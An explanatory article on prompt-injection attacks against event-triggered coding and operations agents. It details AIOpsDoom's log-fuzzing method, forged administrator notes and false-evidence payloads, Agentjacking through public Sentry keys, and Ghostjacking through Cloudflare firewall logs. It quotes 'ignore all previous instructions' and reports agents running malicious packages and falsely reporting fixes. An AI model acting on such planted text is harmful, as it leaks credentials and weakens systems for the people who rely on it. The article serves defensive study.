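# Security risks of AI agents that change code in response to telemetry or outside content

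## What are event-triggered coding agents, and why is their input a security problem?

An event-triggered agent is an AI agent that starts work in response to an event, such as an alert, an error report, a new issue or a scheduled time, instead of waiting for a person to ask. Many of these agents change code, configuration or running systems. They are appealing because they can respond to software failures at night, when engineers are asleep. They are also a security problem because strangers can write part of what they read.

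Suppose a page on a shop's website fails when a customer opens it, and the site's software records the error. A monitoring tool finds the same error repeatedly and raises an alert, which starts an agent. Without anyone at the shop typing anything, the agent reads the records around the error, searches the shop's code for the lines responsible, writes a patch and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that joins the main code only when somebody merges it.

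Companies can buy event-triggered coding agents ready-made. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, offers a template called *Investigate production errors from Datadog* that connects its agent to Datadog, a monitoring service. The template's prompt includes instructions to rank errors by frequency, user impact and recency, to check any theory of the cause against the code, and to write a fix only with high confidence in that cause. It also has rules about tests and the risk of breaking something else, but none about who might have written the error message.

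### From alert to pull request

Telemetry consists of the records that a running system produces about itself and the alerts that monitoring tools derive from them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sort the records into logs, metrics and traces in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of agents that manage IT systems. Logs are text entries about single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are numbers over time, such as processor load or requests per second. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it, so an engineer can see where it slowed down or failed. An alert fires when a value crosses a preset threshold or a pattern looks abnormal.

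Most of a log entry comes from the program, such as the time, the name of the service, and the function that failed. But error messages tend to repeat the input that caused the error, and on a public website that input comes from visitors. If a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the log may include the address they requested. It may also include the "referer" header, which the browser uses to report the page the visitor came from. A visitor with a little skill can set this header to any text. A tainted field is a part of a record whose content an outsider can choose. Telemetry injection means causing a system to record attacker-chosen text in such a field, and it does not require a password.

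Pasquini and colleagues describe three stages in an agent's run. In activation, an alert or other signal arrives and becomes the agent's first input. In analysis, the agent queries the monitoring tools and the system over several rounds, using what it finds in one round to decide what to look for in the next. In action, the agent gives a diagnosis and a remediation (the change that should fix the fault) to an engineer or to another agent that runs the commands. A coding agent usually submits a patch in a pull request.

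The trigger is the event that starts the agent, together with the rule that decides whether that event may start it. Alerts are the most familiar kind of event, but a support ticket, a GitHub comment or a chat message can also start a run. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes ticketing systems that start investigations automatically, and webhooks, which are web addresses where one program notifies another of an event. AWS's agent first compares each new incident with the investigations already under way, typically over the past 20 minutes. If the new incident seems related to one of them, the agent sends its details to that investigation as a "steering message". A later alert can therefore add text to a run that an earlier alert started.

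Outsiders can't choose when a scheduled agent runs, but they may still influence what it reads. For example, Datadog's *Automations* includes a template that scans the last 24 hours of logs, picks the most frequent error and opens a pull request with a fix. Anyone who can make an error the most frequent one in those logs can choose what the agent tries to fix.

### The products in use in late 2026

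Agents attached to error trackers are closest to the opening example. An error tracker collects a program's failures and groups similar ones into an "issue". Sentry, which makes one such tracker, advertises on its agent's sales page, *Seer*, that a new issue at 2am will be a pull request by the time the engineer opens a laptop. According to Sentry's *Autofix*, once a customer enables automation, the agent starts on any issue that has at least 10 events from the last 14 days and that a machine-learning model rates as fixable. The customer decides whether the agent stops after the diagnosis, after a plan or after a pull request. Sentry lets it continue to the pull request on several of its own projects. Sentry can also pass the diagnosis to an outside coding agent from Anthropic, Cursor or GitHub, so this second agent may receive a finished analysis that began as an error message.

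Datadog's counterpart, Bits Code, runs on a schedule or when another Datadog product reports a finding, such as a new error or a security weakness. The customer must choose whether it produces a pull request, a draft pull request or a chat message. According to Datadog's *Bits Code*, the agent "never auto-merges", so a human or another program has to accept the change. TechTarget noted in *DASH 2026*, a report on Datadog's June 2026 conference, that much of the company's loop from detection to repair was still in preview and that nobody outside the company had data on the quality of the fixes.

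Incident-response agents are operations agents, which diagnose faults in running systems and propose or carry out fixes (researchers call them "AIOps agents", for AI in IT operations). Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent starts when an incident matches a response plan, which can filter by severity, affected service, incident type and words in the title. According to Microsoft, a new plan defaults to Autonomous mode, in which the agent carries out its fix without approval. In the alternative, Review mode, an administrator must approve the fix first. Autonomous is the default although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, with two to four weeks of observation before a customer relaxes that requirement. In Microsoft's earlier documentation, response plans defaulted to Review.

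An agent's permissions limit what it can do. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the customer chooses between Reader and Privileged access when creating the agent, and an agent with no assigned resources has no permissions on any. To change anything, a Reader-level agent has to ask an administrator for temporary use of the administrator's own credentials, even in Autonomous mode. Within its permissions, Microsoft states, the agent can run any command that an engineer can run in Azure's command-line tool.

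Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has been more cautious but is moving in the same direction. Tickets and alarms start investigations by its Ops Agent (until recently DevOps Agent), and when the agent proposes a change to infrastructure, AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". AWS could previously list a stronger safeguard against malicious text, which was that the agent's tools could not change anything apart from opening tickets and support cases. On 25 August 2026 the company added "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources stay off until the customer enables them, according to AWS's *What's new*. By 20 November AWS had added guidance on wider actions in GitHub, GitLab and three other outside services, according to its *Document history*.

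GitHub hosts repositories, each of which holds a project's code and its history. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature. A workflow is an automated job that runs when a specified event occurs, such as a new pull request or a comment. According to Microsoft, whose security researchers studied AI agents in GitHub workflows in 2026, GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, which receives the code, the text of the issue or pull request, and various secrets, depending on the configuration. The secrets include tokens, which are digital credentials that let their holder act on a repository, a package registry or a cloud account.

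For years, workflows mostly ran fixed steps, such as tests. In what GitHub calls agentic workflows, a model interprets plain-language instructions and calls tools. Anthropic's Claude Code Action can start on a pull request, read the changes and discussion, and post a review. In more advanced set-ups, it edits files and makes commits, and the project's configuration largely determines what it can access or change. GitHub's Agentic Workflows are more restrictive by default, giving the agent read-only access. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent can request an action, and a separate job with the right permission carries it out if the configuration allows. Allowed actions can include merging pull requests automatically. The compromised release of Cline, an AI coding assistant, shows how serious the consequences of such settings can be.

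General coding agents with automations attached offer the widest choice of triggers. Cursor's *Automations* can start on a schedule, a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a new Sentry issue, an incident in the paging service PagerDuty, or a webhook. By default, every automation that works in a repository can open pull requests. Cursor refuses most runs on pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a project, because it says running external code with the repository's permissions "isn't safe". That rule covers outside code, but outside text can reach the agent more easily, through an issue comment or an error report.

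Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect them to outside services and data. Connecting an MCP server to a Cursor automation gives the agent every tool on that server. Anthropic offers similar scheduled tasks for Claude Code, which start at a set time, on a web request or on a GitHub event. By default, Claude can push code only to branches whose names begin with "claude/", so that unattended runs don't accidentally modify protected or long-lived branches. But a new task also includes all of the user's MCP connectors by default, and Anthropic says Claude may use every tool in them, "including writes, without asking for permission during a run". An agent that cannot push to the main branch might therefore still rewrite a ticket or send a message. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the access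 its task needs. To achieve that here, the user has to remove the connectors the task doesn't need.

### Why a model acts on text it was only meant to read

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text, called the payload, in material that an AI model will read, such as a web page, an issue or a log. The attacker writes the payload so that the model will act on it. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never talks to the model, unlike a user who types a manipulative request into the chat.

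Text in an alert or log can act as an instruction because a language model receives instructions and data together in one input, the context window. A conventional program can keep them apart. A well-written database query, for instance, sends the command first and the visitor's input separately, and the database will not execute that input whatever it contains. A language model computes what to write next from a single sequence of text that includes the operator's instructions, the alert, the log lines and the source code. Developers can label some passages as untrusted and train models to give them less weight. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in those passages, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so. AWS warns in its security advice that a model "can't reliably separate instructions from data in a single context window". Microsoft likewise recommends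 telling the agent that issues and comments are untrusted, but expects this to block only simple exploits.

The flaw would matter little if the model could only produce text. An attack requires a channel that an outsider can write to and an agent that reads it and has permissions the outsider lacks. Microsoft's researchers found such a case in a copy of a large documentation project, where an AI bot handled every new issue and had tools to search the repository, read its files and open a pull request. Somebody opened an issue that posed as a feature request for "diagnostic telemetry" and listed steps to carry out. The bot followed them. It found the right page, added an invisible image tag containing a malicious script, and prepared the change for merging. If anyone had merged it, the script would have run in the browsers of the site's readers and sent their session tokens to the attacker.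 Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test payloads.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project, but here the project's own bot prepared the attacker's change, so it came from inside the project. Platforms restrict outside contributions. For example, GitHub makes pull requests from forks read-only by default, and Cursor mostly will not run on them. Reviewers may well also be less strict with a change from the project's own bot.

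The writable channel is the easiest of the three conditions for operators to overlook. AWS makes its customers responsible for ensuring that only "trusted users" can access the systems that feed its agent, including resources that produce logs. This is sensible advice for an internal ticket queue but close to impossible to follow for a public website, because recording what strangers send is a large part of what the site's logs are for. Pasquini and colleagues assume only that their target uses an operations agent, has a public interface, and records some of the input from that interface in its telemetry. Their attacker has no inside knowledge or privileged access.

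### What changes when nobody starts the run

An attacker who plants text for a chat assistant has to wait until somebody asks a question that leads the model to it. With an event-triggered agent, the attacker can choose when the model reads the text. A new GitHub issue both triggers the agent and carries the payload. With telemetry, the attacker has to plant the payload and then cause enough errors to raise an alert. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of sending a hundred requests for a page that does not exist. If the attempt fails, another event may start another run. Datadog lets customers cap the number of sessions an automation can create in a given period, mainly to control the volume of pull requests, but the cap would also limit the attacker's retries.

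The other change is that nobody is watching when an alert starts the agent at night. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug has some idea of what the fix should look like, and may notice if the agent starts installing software instead.

An approval step brings a person back into the process, but only after the agent has proposed a fix, and with less information to judge it by. In Microsoft's example of an approval request, the administrator sees one sentence of diagnosis, the proposed restart, a note about brief downtime, and two buttons, but not the log lines behind the diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues write their payloads with this reviewer in mind, making the harmful remediation resemble an ordinary, valid one. Approval may also cover only some of the agent's actions. In Microsoft's Review mode, the agent needs approval to change Azure infrastructure, but not to send emails, post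 to Teams or query outside data sources.

A bad run can also affect later ones. Cursor's automations keep notes between runs by default, and the company warns that untrusted input may leave misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs.

### Orders, false evidence and plain mistakes

The documentation bot carried out instructions planted in an issue. A payload can also contain no instructions, only false evidence, such as a log entry that reports a compatibility problem and lists an older version of the database as the fix. An agent that relies on the entry installs the older version, which reopens a security hole that the attacker knows how to use. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the agent's goal is to resolve the incident and the payload offers an easy and plausible way to seem to do so.

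An agent can also misread an incident when no attacker is involved. daily.dev summarises a hands-on test of AWS's agent in which the agent correctly identified every component involved in an incident but recommended the wrong fix. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but such a mistake can do the same damage as an attack, and from the outside it can look just like a successful attack using false evidence.

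The difference matters most when choosing a defence. A filter that searches for commands addressed to an AI may catch planted instructions. It is much less likely to catch a false log entry, which contains only a claim about a database, and it cannot catch the agent's own mistakes. A rule that no agent may downgrade a database without a second engineer's check applies in all three cases.

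## How can an outsider steer an operations agent through its logs?

Attackers were putting false entries into logs long before AI agents read them. In classic log injection, an attacker puts line breaks in input that a program logs without cleaning, so the text after each break looks like a separate entry. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, gives the example of a specially written username that makes a failed login look like a successful one. The attacker aims to fool the administrator or auditor who later reads the log. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University recommends sanitising and validating untrusted input before logging it, and neutralising line breaks is a large part of this.

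An outsider can attack an operations agent without forging a log entry. In the attack that Pasquini and colleagues developed, the program itself writes a correctly formatted log line about a request that really failed, and the attacker supplies only the wording of one field. Neutralising line breaks doesn't prevent this attack, because the payload can be an ordinary sentence on a single line.

Earlier research also considered false telemetry as a way to manipulate AI defenders, but it assumed attackers who already had access to the system. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for simulating attacks on network defenders that learn by trial and error. *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* (Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas, 2025) analyses an attacker who has partially compromised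 a defence agent and wants to steer it. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the 2021 work assumes an attacker with high privileges, such as a remote-control program already running on the target, and that the 2025 attacker can create or alter logs and alerts at will. Attackers with that much access have already done most of the work of breaking in, whereas Pasquini's attacker has access only to the public website.

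### Errors as the way in

Pasquini and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) built a tool called AIOpsDoom that automates the attack. They assume the attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses, how the company has configured it, which inputs reach the telemetry, or whether a person approves the fixes. The attacker starts with information anyone on the internet can find. For example, a port scan shows which network services a machine offers and often reveals the name and version of its web server.

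The attacker then has to get the payload into the telemetry. The most reliable way is to cause an error, because engineers need a record of what was in a failed request to investigate it. *LogJack* (2026), a later study of agents that debug cloud systems, calls getting text into a cloud log "trivially easy" for this reason.

Systems other than websites also have tainted fields. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns agents that investigate break-ins to cloud accounts, points to cloud storage logs. These contain the names of requested files, and whoever makes the request chooses the name. Even a provider that records these names accurately therefore passes the attacker's words to every program that reads the log.

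AIOpsDoom combines a crawler with a fuzzer, a type of tool that sends a program malformed input to see how it reacts. The crawler records the requests that a browser makes while someone clicks around the site. It discards requests for images and other static files and keeps those that accept input, such as logins, searches and additions to a shopping cart. The fuzzer repeats those requests with the payload in place of the normal values in form fields, cookies and headers. It also adds extra parameters, but leaves login tokens unchanged. Finally, it requests pages that don't exist, sometimes with the payload in the address itself, in case the site logs only the address.

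By default, the fuzzer changes one value per request and shuffles all the requests before sending them. An agent may look only at the most recent records, so shuffling gives every kind of request a chance to be among them. In one run against a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 tainted records. A real attacker would not find out which requests had worked, but wouldn't need to, because the agent searches the logs itself.

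The attacker wants to set off an alert because the alert starts the agent, whereas someone scanning a site for weaknesses would normally slow down to avoid one. Pasquini and colleagues set their alert to fire when a site returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds. The fuzzer's requests alone caused enough errors to exceed that threshold, so the same burst of traffic planted the payload and started the agent that would read it.

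The method also works with other triggers. In an extended version of the study, Pasquini and colleagues used an alert for 30 failed logins in 60 seconds and sent more of their requests to the login page. The attack succeeded in all 10 runs. They also left a trail of errors for an agent that starts on a schedule, without an alert, and this worked in 11 of 15 runs. If the agent takes its work from a ticket system that outsiders can use, the attacker could simply file a ticket saying that a page is down.

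### A plausible cause with an easy fix

An attacker who gets text in front of the agent must still get the agent to act on it. Pasquini and colleagues do this through adversarial reward-hacking, which relies on false evidence instead of orders. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that counts as success without doing what its designers wanted, as when a coding agent edits a failing test so that it passes. In the adversarial version, an attacker creates the shortcut and puts it where the agent will find it. Koetzle and Pasquini write in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that the attacker exploits the agent's "eagerness to complete its task."

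The payload begins with an explanation of the incident, which the researchers call the lead, followed by a recommended change, which they call the body. The lead has to fit the alert, which is easy because the attacker also causes the alert. For example, an attacker who sends a flood of requests for missing pages writes a lead that explains why the pages are missing. The body has to look like a reasonable fix for that cause. Details from the port scan, such as the version of the web server, make the payload more convincing.

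An attacker doesn't need much knowledge of IT operations to write a payload. Pasquini and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the results of a port scan, the alert they expected to cause and the harmful change they wanted, and asked it for payloads. In one example, the alert was about failing logins and the harmful change was opening a network port used for file sharing. The model returned ten explanations, each attributing trouble with a different service, such as email or the database, to the closed port.

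Short labels that present the payload as a solution or as a hint from a human also helped the attack. They separate the payload from the surrounding log syntax. Pasquini and colleagues found these labels especially effective against the more capable models, including GPT-4.1.

Plain orders did much worse. Pasquini and colleagues took ten standard injection phrasings from public sources, such as "ignore all previous instructions", and attached one of the same harmful changes to each. They planted these in the social network, where their own payloads had worked best, and switched off the model's external safeguards. None succeeded. In 54% of runs, the agent recognised the text as the work of a bot or an attacker, and in most of the others, it ignored the text.

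This comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard phrasings because several come from attacks on chatbots and make no sense in a server log. One is a complaint about a delayed order, and another is a request for a villain's monologue. The result shows that an attacker can't expect a phrase copied from the internet to work, but an instruction adapted to the setting still might.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, offer some independent evidence. They planted text in synthetic security logs and asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to judge each entry. Direct orders to disregard its instructions never led the model to label an attack as harmless. But without special protection, the model labeled 68% of the malicious entries as harmless when they included a forged note from a security administrator saying the entry was already approved. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen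 Detection and Response* (2026), which covers newer models including Gemini 4, likewise reports that fixed instruction-like strings in log fields rarely work. The administrator's note also contained an instruction, however, so an attacker can evidently get a model to follow an order by attributing it to a believable source.

Pandey and Bhujang's attacker also had a different goal, hiding an intrusion. When the unprotected model was asked to summarise the logs, a forged end-of-log marker followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. The model had no tools, so it could not change anything. Pasquini and colleagues say their method could also be used to hide an intrusion or sabotage important services, but they tested only changes that weaken a system's security.

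### From a failed "follow" to a harmful upgrade

Pasquini and colleagues traced one attack from start to finish on SocialNet, the test social network. The agent used GPT-4o and Flash, an agent framework that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

The attacker starts by sending a request to follow another user. In place of that user's name, the attacker writes that the site's missing-page errors occur because the web server doesn't support the current version of its encryption protocol, and recommends adding a particular package source and upgrading the server from it. Computers download and install software from package sources, so whoever controls this one can get their own programs onto the server.

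SocialNet looks for a user with this very long name and doesn't find one. It writes an error to its log with the time, the line of code that failed, the sender's address, and a message that the user is not registered. The message includes the "name" in full. The entry is accurate, since somebody did ask to follow a user of that name and no such user exists.

The fuzzer's flood of errors then triggers an alert about the site's availability, and the agent begins to investigate. It lists the available metrics and reads those for network transmission errors, dropped packets and memory use. In its fifth step it collects the web server's logs, which contain the planted sentence, then looks at the traces. It concludes that the errors come from an outdated web server without the necessary encryption support, and its fix is to add the attacker's package source and upgrade. Its diagnosis also includes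 the server's exact version, which the payload had not mentioned.

The diagnosis is poor. A browser and a server have to agree on encryption before the server can send a page, so a server that failed at this step couldn't return a "page not found" error. An experienced engineer might well notice this, and might also wonder why a log entry about an unregistered user contains advice on upgrading the web server.

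Pasquini and colleagues ran all their applications in working order. The only problem was the stream of bad requests they were sending, so the correct diagnosis was that somebody was bombarding the site. In many real incidents, the agent would also have a broken component to investigate. The absence of one probably made the attack easier, but it's also realistic, because an attacker can choose to strike when nothing else is wrong.

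### How often the attack worked

The full experiment tested SocialNet and two other applications, an online shop called AstronomyShop and a booking system called HotelReservation. All three come from AIOpsLab, a set of test environments for operations agents. Pasquini and colleagues used two agent frameworks, Flash and ReAct, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to carry out one of three harmful remediations: adding a malicious package source, downgrading a service to a version with known weaknesses, or weakening a security setting, for example by switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and rebuilt the system before each trial.

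The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent framework | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remediation | Downgrade 93%, malicious package source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the remediation the attacker wanted, as judged by another model, o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of o4-mini's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The agent didn't have to carry out the remediation, and nobody went on to break into the system. At a company where an engineer approves every fix, the 90% would be how often the engineer receives a harmful proposal.

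Downgrades probably worked best because engineers do fix incidents by reverting to an earlier version. The agent framework made hardly any difference, even though Flash includes extra steps for reflecting on what the agent has found.

HotelReservation was the hardest target because an outsider can leave text only in its traces, and those traces contain only the addresses of the requested pages. Web addresses can't include spaces and many other characters, so software replaces them with codes. The planted sentence therefore reached the agent badly garbled, and the agent often ignored it.

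AstronomyShop resisted the attack for another reason. It produces far more telemetry that outsiders can't influence, so the agent was less likely to come across a tainted record. Every 100 requests produced only about 5 or 6 tainted records on AstronomyShop, compared with about 22 on HotelReservation, yet the attack worked more often on AstronomyShop. Three applications provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that a few readable sentences help an attacker more than many garbled ones.

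In the extended version of the study, the attack succeeded least often with the combination of HotelReservation, Flash and GPT-4.1, in 9 of 15 trials. Repeated attempts would improve the attacker's odds. If each attempt is independent and has a 60% chance of success, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. However, the agent recognised the attack in some of the failed trials, and a warning from the agent could lead the company to block the attacker before the next attempt.

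The same agent, Flash with GPT-4.1, succeeded in half of its runs on 12 routine tasks from AIOpsLab with no attacker involved. When Pasquini and colleagues attacked it, it adopted their remediation 82% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they make the attack less surprising, because real faults are hard to diagnose and the payload provides a complete answer.

GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o because it more often detected that the tainted records looked broken and contained information that didn't belong. Pasquini and colleagues take this as a sign that smarter models are safer, but two models from one company can't establish that. The versions tested date from August 2024 and April 2025, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the models that companies use in late 2026.

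The researchers also assumed a defender who was unaware of this kind of attack, and in the main experiment nothing removed visitors' text from the telemetry before the agent read it. A filter that the researchers designed stopped all of their attacks, while the existing injection detectors they tried missed most or all of the payloads. But the attacker in the experiment was also quite limited. The fuzzer sent its requests without learning from the results, whereas a patient human attacker could watch how the site responded and adjust the payload.

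### False numbers with no planted text

These attacks all use text, but an attacker might also be able to steer an agent by falsifying numbers alone.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses between Python libraries (packages of ready-made code) based on how often code runs successfully with each. An attacker sends false reports that secure libraries have failed and that a malicious one has worked. The malicious library then appears to have a higher success rate, so the agent recommends it to later users.

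Zhang and colleagues use this attack as an illustration in their position paper on the need for better monitoring, and they report no experiment with it. They also don't explain how the attacker gets false reports into the statistics, which affects who could carry out the attack. If the reports come from users' own computers, anyone who can run many copies of the tool could send whatever results they like. An attacker would need inside access if the reports come from the company's own test machines, as in the earlier work on network defenders.

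False numbers also give an attacker less precise control over the agent than planted text does. Planted text can name a package source that the agent has never encountered, while a false success rate can only push the agent towards an option it is already considering. The attacker therefore first has to get the malicious library into the statistics, which may not be hard where anyone can publish a library.

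AIOpsDoom partly shows what an attacker can do with numbers alone. When the agent ignored one of the ten standard phrasings, the flood of errors had still triggered the agent, which usually proposed a remediation for them. The numbers determined what the agent worked on, but the harmful remediation came from the text. The errors were also real, unlike the reports in Zhang and colleagues' example, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to invented errors.

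Zhang and colleagues suggest several checks that might reveal falsified statistics. A company could compare the events that users' software sent with those that its analytics system received. It could also look for unauthorised changes to the definition of success, or for a single customer who accounts for an unusual share of the results, such as 90% of the failures for one tool. The first check would catch an attacker who alters reports in transit. It would miss one who sends false reports from their own computer, because the events sent and received would match. An attacker with enough accounts could also spread the false reports so that no single customer stands out.

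## How do error trackers and security alerts carry instructions to coding agents?

An attacker can plant text in an error tracker by inventing an error and submitting it. This is easier than planting text in a website's logs, which usually requires making something on the site fail. Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated the attack in June 2026 and named it Agentjacking. It sent fake errors to the error tracker Sentry for coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to read.

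### A key that anyone can use

Much of a website's code runs in the visitor's browser, so many of its errors happen there. To learn about them, the site's owner puts Sentry's software in the page along with a key called a Data Source Name (DSN), which tells the software where to send its reports. The browser needs the key to report errors, so every visitor receives it and can copy it from the page's code.

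According to Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)*, DSN keys are "safe to keep public because they only allow submission of new events", although the company admits that people can abuse them. Sentry's help page *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says it is not, because the key doesn't let anyone read, change or delete data. A reply in *DSN private/public*, a thread on Sentry's forum, describes the worst case as somebody sending events to your account, and adds that all analytics services have this problem.

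That was a reasonable view when only people read error reports, because a prankster could do little more than fill a project with junk and waste an engineer's time. If a coding agent reads the reports, anyone with the key can send text to a program that runs commands.

Tenet wasn't the first to notice the risk. In an audit on 5 May 2026, the security company Snyk (2026) gave a medium-risk warning to an add-on that lets coding agents fetch Sentry reports, because the agent uses text from strangers to decide what to do next. The data company Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* warns that the company's own Sentry connector passes on event tags word for word, including values that users supplied. Redpanda made the connector read-only, so an agent can't use it to close or edit issues. This protects the records in Sentry but not the developer's computer, where Agentjacking does its damage.

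### From a fake report to a running program

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker copies the key from the target's website and uses it to send Sentry one made-up error. The error message is written in markdown, a simple way of formatting headings and blocks of code, and contains a section headed "Resolution" with a command for the agent to run.

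Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the fake report along with the others. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the attacker's formatting makes the planted section look identical to Sentry's own template. The agent mistakes the command for Sentry's advice and runs it. The command downloads a malicious package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and runs it with the developer's full privileges. The package can collect AWS keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories, and send them to the attacker.

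The payload contains an order. Plain orders worked poorly in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, but this one appears to come from the tool that the developer told the agent to consult. Pandey and Bhujang's forged note from an administrator worked in a similar way.

Tenet emphasises that every step in this chain is authorised. Sentry accepts the report because the key is valid. The agent is allowed to read the report because the developer connected the agent to Sentry, and to run commands because the developer gave it a terminal. Developers also routinely install packages from npm. Security software that looks for stolen passwords or known malware therefore has little to detect.

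Calling the last step "authorised" is a stretch, though, since nobody at the company agreed to send its AWS keys to a stranger. The package could send them because it had the developer's access and no network rule stopped it.

The agent also runs the command while it is still investigating, before it has written a patch, so requiring a person to approve every pull request would come too late. Datadog promises that its own agent never merges changes automatically, for example, but that would not prevent this kind of attack.

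### What Tenet's numbers count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a valid key that an attacker could use to submit errors. This figure doesn't show how many of them let an AI agent read their error reports, and Tenet reported testing the attack on far fewer. The figure probably also understates how many keys are public. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, close to 4 million developers use Sentry, and any who use it to monitor a public web page have to publish a key.

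Accounts differ on what Tenet's figure of "over 100" counts. Tenet's summary says that over 100 agents acted on planted errors in controlled testing. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, writes that the agents belonged to more than 100 organisations, including a company worth roughly $250 billion. The Hacker News uses the figure for all the organisations Tenet tested, whether or not the attack worked.

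The difference affects how to read the 85% success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives that rate as a single figure for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. If Tenet tested just over 100 organisations and succeeded at 85% of them, fewer than 100 agents may have run the code. If more than 100 agents ran it, and that was 85% of attempts, Tenet must have made at least 118 attempts. The percentage could also come from separate laboratory runs.

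It is also unclear how Tenet measured the 85% success rate. Somebody who plants an error in a stranger's project can tell when an agent runs the command, because the program it runs can contact their server. They normally can't tell when an agent reads the report and refuses, or when no agent opens it. To count those failures, Tenet would have needed control of the agents or help from the organisations. So the 85% is probably the chance that an agent runs the command once it has read the report. The chance that a fake report sent to an arbitrary company succeeds must be lower, since many companies have no agent reading their errors.

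Some press coverage overstated the test's results. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the test as "successfully compromising several Fortune 500 companies". Tenet claims that agents at organisations of that size executed its code in a controlled test, which is alarming but does not amount to a break-in.

### Why a warning to the agent didn't help

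Tenet also tried instructing the agents to treat outside data as untrusted, but the agents ran the malicious code anyway. Sternberg argues in TechSpective that an agent that finds what looks like a real problem reasons its way to the fix and then treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so the warning about outside data never seems to apply.

This is plausible, and it fits the success Pasquini and colleagues had with false evidence. But it is an interpretation of what the agents did, and neither TechSpective nor Infosecurity Magazine gives a separate success rate for agents that had the warning. The warning may have stopped some of the attacks. Tenet evidently still sees some value in warnings, because agent-jackstop, its free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, includes one among several protections.

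### Sentry's response

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June, six days before publishing it, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the root cause, which it reportedly called "technically not defensible". The phrase seems to have reached the press through Tenet, but it is consistent with what Sentry has written about its keys. A report of a real crash in a visitor's browser and a fake report arrive the same way, with the same key. Replacing the key wouldn't help for long, because the new one would have to appear on the same public page.

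Sternberg doesn't dispute this, but he doesn't think it excuses anyone. He compares it to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had settled who was responsible for what. Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with a report once it leaves Sentry's servers, and Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate package from a malicious one.

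However, Sentry controls how its MCP server presents a report. It could label the fields that outsiders can fill in, or remove their formatting so that a planted heading no longer looks like one of Sentry's own. The attacker's words would still reach the agent, but they would be easier to distinguish from Sentry's.

Sentry instead made a smaller change, adding a service-wide filter that blocks one specific string from the payload. The filter would stop someone who copied Tenet's test exactly, but an attacker could get past it by changing the wording.

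### Ghostjacking and the blocked request

At the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026, Tenet presented Ghostjacking, a broader version of the attack that used Cloudflare and Datadog as well as Sentry. The Cloudflare demonstration stands out because the attacker doesn't even need a public key, and the company's firewall works as intended.

Cloudflare sits between many websites and their visitors, and its web application firewall blocks requests that look like attacks. In Tenet's demonstration, the attacker deliberately sends such a request, with the payload in the "user agent" header, where a browser identifies itself. The firewall blocks the request and records the header word for word. This is telemetry injection through a bad request, as in Pasquini and colleagues' attack, but here the text never has to reach the website.

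SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the payload is disguised as security scanner output describing a problem with the site's DNS settings. DNS translates a domain name into a server's address. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests, it reads the false finding and changes the site's DNS records to "fix" the problem. The attacker can then receive the company's web and email traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the agent also reports the issue as resolved.

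The agent in the demonstration ran in Cursor and had one Cloudflare tool for reading the logs and another for changing settings. Without the second tool, it could have recommended the change to the analyst but not made it.

Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among Anthropic's newest models. If that means nine successes in exactly ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, by another security vendor, PointGuard AI, cautions against generalising the result to every model or deployment.

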